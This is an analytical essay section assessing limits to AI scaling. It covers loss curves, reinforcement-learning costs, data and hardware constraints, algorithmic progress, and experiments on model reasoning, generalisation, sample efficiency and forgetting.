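Critics also raised the floor as an objection. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) replies that the floor makes things worse. For large models, the constant floor makes up most of the total loss, so the effective exponent of the total loss drops from about 0.33 to between 0.05 and 0.1, or lower. The mathematics is right, but the effective exponent is a strange way to score a model. As a model approaches the floor, its total loss stops falling and its effective exponent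 goes to zero, so a perfect predictor would get the worst possible score. A small effective exponent could mean that models improve too slowly or that they have little left to learn.

Succi and colleagues have a better argument about where small exponents come from, based on a theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. In that theory, the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Any dataset with d above 40 then has an exponent below 0.1, and Succi and colleagues put d for language at around 100. This would explain why brute force takes so many resources, but it doesn't show how low the loss has to go before a model can do a scientist's job.

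The average loss is little help with that question because it weights every token equally. Suppose a 1,000-token solution to a problem depends on one token, and a better model gives the correct choice a probability of 90 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average falls by only 0.0045. The change would be almost invisible on an ordinary loss curve, even though the model would have gone from nearly always failing to usually succeeding.

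Each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 70 times as much computation as the one before. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, each increase should cut the loss by 19 per cent, and users noticed the difference. Ord grants that real-world effects may scale much better than the technical measures do.

Different models with nearly the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models set the loss beside a capability index that combines many tests:

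| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three evidently have very similar pretrained networks, and o1 and o3 owe their extra 15 and 22 points to what OpenAI did afterwards. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. (This is the Jared Kaplan of the 2020 paper, who is now chief science officer at Anthropic.)

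Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no known scale of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. A rise from 127 to 137 on a capability index need not be the same improvement as a rise from 137 to 147. A claim that progress is exponential or has hit a wall may therefore depend more on the chosen measure than on the models. Asking about particular tasks avoids this problem. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) proposes treating any wall as specific to one task, one resource and one range of budgets, then testing it, for example by training for longer to see whether the earlier slope returns.

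### The disappointments of 2025 and the curve of 2026

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the closest thing to a public test of scaling pretraining alone. According to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5. The new model's writing had more feeling, but it made no substantial gains in mathematics or science, where smaller models trained to reason did better. OpenAI charged programmers 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o for it and retired it within months. Coveney and Succi use GPT-4.5 as their main example of diminishing returns.

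GPT-5 followed in August 2025, after Sam Altman had compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert. Many users were unimpressed, some demanded GPT-4o back, and critics, including Marcus, took the launch as confirmation that scaling had stopped working. The launch was a poor test of scaling, however. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took *less* training computation than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was getting more from reinforcement learning per dollar. GPT-5 was also better than its predecessor, o3, which needed about three times as many tokens to match it in tests of programming and science questions.

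In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that pretraining loss tracks the underlying progress of AI, and that other methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining creates. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much computation as GPT-4 and reached 0.876, a reduction of about 4 per cent. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

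*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) argues that the data refute the claim that pretraining has hit a wall. Anthropic's loss curve supports this. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that an unreleased model from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher capability score than the company's best public model.

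The exact rate is uncertain, because the fast stretch covers less than a year and OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase. A company that trains on more and better code will do well on such a test even if its models improve less elsewhere. Kaplan also warns that developers can change the result by altering the training mix or the format of the test. A falling curve also doesn't show why the loss fell. Pachocki writes of "fundamental pretraining advancements", which sounds like new ideas as much as bigger budgets.

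Investors and executives who saw a ceiling late in 2024 were broadly right about pretraining at the time, since OpenAI's loss was barely falling. But Epoch AI found that its capability index had begun rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures. It would therefore have been wrong to forecast from the loss curve that capabilities would stop improving.

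*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (December 2025) suggested that scaling alone faces an intrinsic limit, and compared a language model to a dog that can fetch every physicist's papers but can't derive general relativity. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced the following year are hard to describe as retrieval. But those systems relied on more than text prediction at larger scale, so the proofs don't show what larger text predictors could have done by themselves.

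### How far reinforcement learning can scale

If reinforcement learning sustained progress while pretraining slowed, its own limits matter. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates them from charts that OpenAI published. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, giving the model o1 100 times more computation while answering raised its score from about 20 to 80 per cent. Training it with 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The second gain is about half the first, so going from 20 to 80 per cent would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. This is consistent with data from o3, whose score rose from about 26 to 88 per cent with a 10,000-fold increase.

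Ord then cites two older estimates that using 1,000 times more computation to answer improves performance about as much as using 100 times more in pretraining. A hundredfold increase in pretraining is roughly one GPT generation. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as computation at answering time, so matching one generation would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning computation.

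Companies could afford the first millionfold increase in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. Raising reinforcement learning from 1 per cent of the pretraining cost to 10 per cent adds only about 9 per cent to the total training cost. But by July 2025, xAI appeared to be spending as much on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining it. Another tenfold increase from that level would multiply the total training cost by 5.5. Another millionfold increase would require replacing each of xAI's 200,000 chips with five data centres and using as much electricity as the world produces in five years.

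The underlying problem with reinforcement learning is that each attempt provides little information. In pretraining, a text of 10,000 tokens at a loss of 2 nats per token provides about 29,000 bits. An attempt of the same length at a mathematics problem may provide only one bit, right or wrong. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining. But one bit about whether a proof works can be more useful than many bits about word choice, which is presumably why reinforcement learning has worked anyway.

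Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the numbers, objecting that Ord is reading slopes from a handful of points and that better training algorithms can change those slopes. In one study, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at much smaller scales. The paper also disputes how persistent the cost of long reasoning is. In April 2025, a score of about 27 per cent on the hard mathematics benchmark FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens; by December, it took a newer model 5 million, at about a third of the price. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year, but warns that small models trained to imitate large ones may look better on benchmarks than they are.

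Ord expected perhaps another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before the gains that took little extra compute ran out. The models of 2026 went a good deal further without anything like a millionfold increase in compute. His calculation is still a warning about scaling up the 2025 recipe, but developers did not have to rely on that recipe.

### Human text and synthetic data

Pretraining also needs text. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They projected that if trends continued, developers would use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The largest training sets that companies disclosed in 2025 held 30 to 40 trillion tokens. If such sets grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, they will reach 300 trillion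 around the end of 2027.

The usual rule, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes from Hoffmann's work, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, 300 trillion tokens of text are enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations (6 × parameters × tokens). A run of 10²⁶ operations needs only about 18 trillion tokens, so the supply of text leaves room for runs a few hundred times larger. Marcus is right that exponential growth in data can't continue much beyond runs of that size.

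Developers can work around a shortage of new text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating a dataset up to four times is almost as good as using new text, but that the benefit fades with more repetition. Images, video and audio add much more data, though nobody knows how much training on video improves a model's performance on physics or writing.

Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, could in principle be unlimited. Coveney and Succi worry that it degrades the models trained on it, and it can, because rare facts get lost. If a fact appears once in every million sentences and a model writes a million sentences for its successor, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the successor cannot learn it. After several generations, the rare material disappears. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated such a collapse in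 2024, but they let generated text replace most or all of the human text. In later experiments that kept the human text and added generated text to it, the models did not collapse.

Synthetic data can be better than what people write if something filters out the errors, as tests do for programs. Good synthetic data is therefore easiest to make in fields where answers can be checked, and a shortage of human text would hurt most in fields such as history or management, where sceptics already expect the least progress.

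### Chips, electricity and capital

The most thorough attempt to estimate the physical limits is *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024). They asked how large a single training run each constraint would allow by 2030, and gave these central estimates:

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁹ |
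| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Data, including images and video | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays in passing signals between and within chips | 3 × 10³¹ |

The estimates are very uncertain, by about a factor of ten either way for electricity. Even so, they concluded that training runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, were probably feasible. That increase would cut the total loss by 37 per cent under Kaplan's 2020 formula, and would remove about three quarters of the loss above the irreducible floor under Hoffmann's.

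At the historical growth rate of fourfold a year, the projection reaches about 4 × 10²⁷ operations at the end of 2026. The hardware has roughly kept up. In October 2025, Anthropic arranged for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips to come online during 2026. A gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, can power about 500,000 of Nvidia's 2025 chips. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed for 100 days, those chips would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, matching the projection.

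Disclosed training runs have not kept up with the trend. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and often far fewer. That is less than a fortieth of the trend level. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) states that the figure includes reinforcement learning, but a commenter there notes that Anthropic said only "most", so the largest models could have exceeded it. Prices also suggest that they did. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) infers that Claude Mythos is about five times larger than its predecessors because its price is about five times higher.

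Companies have been buying the chips that Epoch AI expected, but using them to serve users and run many experiments rather than for larger training runs. Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending found that the final training runs of released models accounted for only a minority of its research computation. Companies also limit the size of their models to what they can afford to run for millions of customers. These are not physical barriers to larger runs, but they mean that almost nobody outside the companies knows what a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations with current methods would produce.

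Electricity should limit scaling before chips do, according to Epoch AI's estimates. In 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute calculated that the largest training run of 2030 would need between 4 and 16 gigawatts. Developers can spread a run over several sites or build their own gas plants, so getting enough power depends mainly on money and permits.

Money looks like the tighter limit. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft told investors early in 2026 to expect about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, some 60 per cent more than in 2025. Four more years of 60 per cent growth would bring their annual spending to $4.3 trillion in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's likely output. Investors might finance that if AI revenue grows as fast, and Ord describes how revenue from each generation of models could fund the next. They are unlikely to finance it for long on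 the promise of future revenue alone. The fourfold annual growth in training compute of the past decade will therefore probably have to slow around 2030 unless AI has started to transform the economy by then.

Anyone who claims that scaling is possible but unaffordable therefore has to hold that transformative AI requires more than about 10²⁹ operations. How hard that is to defend depends on how much capability a developer can get out of each operation.

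### What better algorithms do to the argument

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues placed many models and benchmarks on a single scale of ability. They estimated that the computation a model needed to reach a given point on that scale fell about sixfold each year. Earlier estimates, which Ord used, had put the reduction at about threefold a year.

If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2030 would be as capable as one trained with 1.3 × 10²⁹ operations using the methods of 2026. Better algorithms alone would then match the expansion of hardware that Epoch AI thought feasible. If computation also grew fourfold a year, the two together would deliver the "million times" of the 2020 formula in about four and a half years, instead of the ten that computation alone would take.

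The companies' own accounts agree that algorithms matter a great deal. Kaplan writes that they have dominated the growth in capability in recent years. Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 work with Kaplan and also co-founded Anthropic, attributes a large part of the recent gains to them (自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026). Both made their names by showing how much could be gained from scale, so their emphasis on algorithms is striking. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress.

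Sceptics can reasonably claim some support from this. If scale had been enough, companies would have had less need of new methods, and the increase in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would have impressed more people. Ord adds that new methods reduce the resources needed to reach every point on the curve but don't make the curve less steep, so each further gain still takes the same huge multiple of resources.

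But a sixfold saving every year is very different from a single saving, because exponentially growing requirements are much easier to meet when the effectiveness of resources also grows exponentially. The slope may also change. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations help large models more than small ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a design reduces the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Such a design would raise an exponent of 0.050 to about 0.056 over that range, so halving the loss would take about 260,000 times more computation instead of a million times more. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* likewise predicts that the exponent for data could rise to 0.5.

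Whether algorithmic progress counts for or against the sceptical case depends mostly on what the new algorithms are. Faster training procedures, cleaner data and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token all belong to the current paradigm as companies practise it. Progress from these methods is evidence against the view that the 2026 recipe would stall for lack of data or power. The sceptics would have evidence on their side if ability levelled off until someone found a structurally different method, then rose and levelled off again. *Coupled Scaling* conjectures that progress comes in steps like this, and says that establishing it would take matched experiments on both sides of a step. The shift to reasoning models in 2024 may have been such a step. If so, it came while the loss curve was nearly flat and took the industry a few months.

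Some of the apparent savings behind the sixfold rate come from training small models on the output of large ones, without counting the computation used for the large models. Researchers also need computation to find out which ideas work at scale, and Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If money for chips ran short around 2030, algorithmic progress would probably slow as well, unless AI systems had taken over enough of the research to make up for it.

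## Controlled experiments on reasoning, generalisation and learning

Researchers use controlled experiments to test whether a model can follow an argument, cope with an unfamiliar problem or learn from a few examples, which loss curves do not show. They change one thing at a time, such as the numbers in a problem or the length of its solution. The results of this kind that sceptics cite most date from 2024 and 2025, and several look weaker in light of newer models and better statistics.

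### Altered school problems

GSM8K, public since 2021, is a collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. A model may score well on it because it saw the answers in training. To check for this, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range of scores on the variants. The researchers concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not really reason.

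GSM-Symbolic found that adding an irrelevant remark to maths problems cut models' accuracy by up to 65 per cent. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

These results are now out of date, and part of the case was weak from the start. Mirzadeh and colleagues took it as a sign of fragile reasoning that a model's score could vary by 12 or 15 points between sets of 100 variants, but chance alone could produce that spread. If a model gets 80 per cent of such questions right, its score on each set will vary by luck with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. If all the questions were equally hard, the best and worst of 50 sets would typically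 differ by about 18 points.

The fall in average scores is better supported, though not for every model. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test on 20 of the open models, using a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty, and found a statistically significant fall in only 8. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained some of the remaining effect. Still, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20, so some models probably did depend on the familiar versions. Długosz and colleagues did not retest OpenAI's models or the irrelevant remarks, so their work does not affect the kiwi result.

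In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested later models on the same variants. They also had language models rewrite the stories while keeping the calculation the same, for instance by changing a spreading plague to a spreading rumour. The table gives the change in accuracy from the original problems, in percentage points.

| Model | New names and numbers | New story | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
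| Llama 3.1 405B | −3.4 | −6.8 | −9.7 |
| o3 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.9 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | −1.3 | −2.6 | −7.6 |

By 2025, changing the names and numbers in problems lowered the best models' scores by a point or two. The larger drops are harder to interpret because Singh and colleagues discarded some rewritten problems that looked easy but did not filter the originals in the same way, which explains part of the drop.

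Models can also answer an altered puzzle as if it were the famous original. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested this with 149 altered versions of well-known puzzles. The reasoning model o3 solved 60 per cent of them and the older GPT-4o solved 30 per cent. Of the puzzles that only one of the two models solved, o3 solved 48 and GPT-4o solved 3. Long reasoning evidently makes this error less common, but in 2025 it often failed to prevent it.

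### The Tower of Hanoi and the length of an answer

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers took 25 samples at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

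On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. Two other results looked especially bad for the reasoning models. As the puzzles neared the size at which scores fell to zero, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. They also did no better when the prompt gave them the solution method and they only had to carry it out.

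The length of the answer alone can cause a collapse. To solve the puzzle with n disks, a player must move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 moves in total. Suppose a model gets each move right with 99.9 per cent probability, and writing a move takes 10 tokens.

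| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

As the puzzle grows from 8 to 12 disks, the model's success rate falls from 77 per cent to 2 per cent, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. At 13 disks the answer no longer fits into 64,000 tokens, so even a model that made no mistakes would score zero.

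The estimate of 10 tokens per move comes from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. It also points out that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, pairs of people cross a river in a boat under rules about who may be left with whom, and if the boat holds three, there is no solution for six or more pairs. Apple had counted it as a failure when models did not solve them. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, instead of the moves themselves, several models solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens.

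Lawsen's reply does not explain all the results. He ran only a few trials and conceded that most models collapsed before nine disks, far below the token limit. Perhaps they cut their answers short, since one wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". A constant error rate per move doesn't fit the results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. A success rate of 95 per cent there would imply about 66 per cent at eight disks, yet almost none of its attempts at that size were correct. It also failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

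In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) separated the explanations by removing the length limit, asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. On River Crossing, the objection was right. When given only solvable puzzles, the model solved ones with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which take up to 200 moves. It struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work.

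Newer models solve harder puzzles but still fail once the difficulty rises far enough, at least without tools. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles at rising levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved logic puzzles up to the sixth level, while most others failed from the third, but no model solved the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs. Utsho and colleagues argue that real reasoning would degrade gradually, so a sudden collapse shows shallow pattern matching. Their own formula contradicts this. It gives the chance of success as p to the power of the number of steps, where p is the chance of getting each step right, and so predicts a sudden collapse for any reasoner that makes occasional slips. People make such slips too, as in the paper's worked example of the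 water puzzle, which stops one pour short of the goal.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gives more detail on where the slips happen. The study supplied the solution method and had the models make each move in a separate call. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of coloured pieces change places, most moves were almost always right, but a few went wrong more than half the time. OpenAI's o4-mini typically lost a piece while copying out a long row of identical ones. Voting could not correct these errors because most of the answers shared them. Having the model predict eight moves ahead and combining the overlapping predictions raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 76 per cent with 13 pieces on each side. GPT-5.2 reached 80 per cent with 17 on each side, but used about 44 million tokens for a solution of 323 moves.

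On the Tower of Hanoi, errors are rarer and more random, so voting works very well. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using small models without long reasoning. For each move, their system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

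1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, a lead of three votes gives a 34 per cent chance of completing the whole puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of four gives 99 per cent. LeCun's formula for accumulating errors leaves out this kind of recovery. But people had told the system how to divide the task into steps, which is often the hard part of real work.

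Models working alone therefore did collapse as Apple reported, but much of the collapse came from unreliable execution rather than failure to understand the puzzle. A company that needs a million correct steps would use a program or a voting scheme. The experiments provide less evidence about problems that nobody knows in advance how to solve.

### Reasoning outside the training data

A model might write out convincing steps only because its training data contained similar ones. Large models are trained on so much text that researchers can rarely tell whether a problem is new to them, so some researchers train small models from scratch on artificial tasks instead. In 2025, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University trained models to apply two operations to strings of letters. One operation replaced each letter with another further along the alphabet, and the other moved the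 letters to new positions. The models wrote out intermediate steps and made no errors on combinations of operations from the training data, but their accuracy fell almost to zero on new combinations of the same operations. They also failed on strings slightly longer or shorter than those in the training data, and Zhao and colleagues called chain-of-thought reasoning a "mirage".

Other small models have generalised much better. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) trained transformers to write out a structured "chain of computation" for planning puzzles. On a block-stacking puzzle, the success rate for problems of size 38 was 10 per cent after five training examples, 86 per cent after 10 examples and 100 per cent after 30. On the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, a transformer succeeded with up to 40 per cent of the data held out of training, but failed at 45 per cent.

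The two results are compatible, because a training procedure can find either a general rule or a set of shortcuts, depending partly on the format of the steps and the variety of the examples. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) take the sceptical view in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, arguing that the ability to recombine known parts rarely comes "for free" and that today's models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have precise concepts to build on. They propose writing down similar structures for medicine, law and other fields and generating training examples from them. They would still train neural networks on those examples, so their argument is more against relying on raw web text than against deep learning.

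Zhao's experiment also supports a narrower conclusion than "mirage" suggests, because its models were trained only on a few operations on letters. A little further training on the new kind of problem quickly fixed the failures. A developer who knew what was missing could easily do this, but it doesn't help a model that encounters something new during a task.

### One attempt or many

Reinforcement learning drove much of the progress of 2024 and 2025, so it matters whether it teaches models anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after such training. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

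pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems. Training raises the chance to 90 per cent on six of them and lowers it to zero on the other four. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 5 per cent on average and the trained model 54 per cent. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 99 per cent and the trained model 60 per cent.

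Yue and colleagues tested several families of models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt, but worse when given many. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained ones used. On this reading, reinforcement learning makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, but also makes it lose some of the rarer ones. Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

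However, pass@k with a large k can count lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. In 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead however many attempts they allowed.

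Other researchers found problems on which the base model failed completely. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for far longer than usual and on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on text, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two of them in a row. The model could then combine more than two, which it had not practised. Training the same model on correct examples did not have this effect.

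Apple's puzzle data support the same conclusion. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning and ordinary models given the same number of tokens solved about as many problems on an older mathematics test, as Yue's result would predict. On medium-sized puzzles, however, the reasoning models kept an advantage that extra attempts did not remove.

Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a batch of 64 will almost always contain nothing to reinforce. Training first on easier problems of the same kind can raise the odds until successes begin to appear. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this takes models beyond what their base models can do. Yue's result therefore describes one common way of doing reinforcement learning, and is weak evidence of a limit on reinforcement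 learning in general.

Even pure sharpening can help a lot. In a task with 20 consecutive stages, a model that gets each stage right 5 per cent of the time will practically never finish, while one that gets each right 90 per cent of the time will finish in about one case in eight. Without a way to check each stage, no practical number of attempts would make up for the first model's lower accuracy.

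### Learning from little experience

Sutton and Sutskever criticise how models learn more than how they reason. A child learns a language from fewer than 100 million words, while a model trained on 30 trillion tokens processes about 200,000 times as much text. Many skills don't produce text on that scale. For example, few people publish transcripts of psychotherapy sessions or private negotiations.

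Some of the gap comes from how developers train their models. In the 2023 BabyLM challenge, researchers trained language models on no more than 100 million words. The best entries beat some models trained on trillions of words on the challenge's tests of grammar and language understanding. In 2021, a system called EfficientZero matched typical human scores on a set of Atari games after two hours of play, while DeepMind's 2015 system had needed weeks of play. These results are narrow. They show that neural networks can learn from much less data than companies usually give them, but not that a small dataset could produce a frontier model.

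A trained model also learns much faster than an untrained one. People bring years of experience to a new job, so it may be fairer to compare a person with a pretrained model on the same new task. In 2024, Google tested its Gemini 1.5 model on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Given a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences, the model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit came from the example sentences and very little from the grammatical explanations. A person learning the language would presumably get more out of the explanations.

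The importance of sample efficiency depends on the use. A company can train one model on the experience of millions of users and copy the result everywhere, so slow learning need not prevent it from automating a common job. Slow learning is a more serious problem in work where each case is different and the experience exists in one place, such as running a particular laboratory.

### Keeping what is learned

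The model retains nothing from the Kalamang lesson once the conversation ends. A developer could train the model on the lesson, but training on new material tends to destroy old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two weights shows how learning a new problem can make a network forget an old one. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, with w₁ = w₂ = 1. It then trains on a new example with inputs 1 and 0, for which the correct answer is 3. Gradient descent raises w₁ to 3 but doesn't change w₂, because the second input is 0. The network now answers 4 to the old problem. The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would solve both problems, but nothing in the new example leads training towards them. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this kind of forgetting in 1989, after a network that had learned to add one to a number lost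 that ability while learning to add two.

One remedy is to protect the weights that matter most for old skills. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2017 to minimise

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. The constant λ sets how strongly the method protects old skills. If λ is too high, the network can't learn the new task, and if it is too low, the network forgets the old one.

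Replay, which mixes some old data into the new, is simpler and works well. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues used it to update language models, which then matched models retrained on all the data. Old text had to make up only 5 per cent of the training mix when the new text resembled it, but 25 per cent when the new text switched from English to German. Companies can therefore keep a model up to date with periodic training, but letting each copy learn safely from its own work every day is harder.

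Newer methods try to reduce forgetting. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a language model a large table of memory slots. When they trained it on new facts, they changed only the slots that responded mainly to those facts. The model's score on general knowledge questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent after ordinary training, and it learned the new facts equally well. In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues described a method in which a model teaches itself. One copy sees a worked demonstration, and a second copy, which does not see it, learns to produce the same answers. Because these answers are in the model's own style, learning them disturbs its other skills less. A single model learned several skills one after another without losing the earlier ones. This is real progress on forgetting, but learning a few skills in a laboratory is still far from learning throughout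 years in a job.

Developers mostly avoid the problem by using long contexts and saved notes, which are enough for many facts, such as a customer's preferences or the layout of a codebase. This works less well as the record grows. Yufeng Du and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer inputs made models worse at solving problems, even when the models could repeat every relevant passage perfectly. Some skills, such as playing the violin, are also difficult to write down, so reading notes about them isn't enough to learn them.

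*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests memory and planning together in simulated research projects, where an agent has to use what it finds at one stage in the next. A strong model at high reasoning effort completed 8 of 14 eight-stage projects, while an oracle, an idealised solver used for comparison, completed 13. On projects with 12 to 20 stages, the model's success rate was at most 40 per cent. The paper attributes the remaining difficulty to memory and planning. But completing 8 of 14 eight-stage projects corresponds to a success rate of about 93 per cent per stage, and at that rate a model would complete only about a third of 16-stage projects, even if its memory never got worse. Showing that memory is the cause would take an experiment that gives the model a perfect record of the earlier stages and measures how much it improves.

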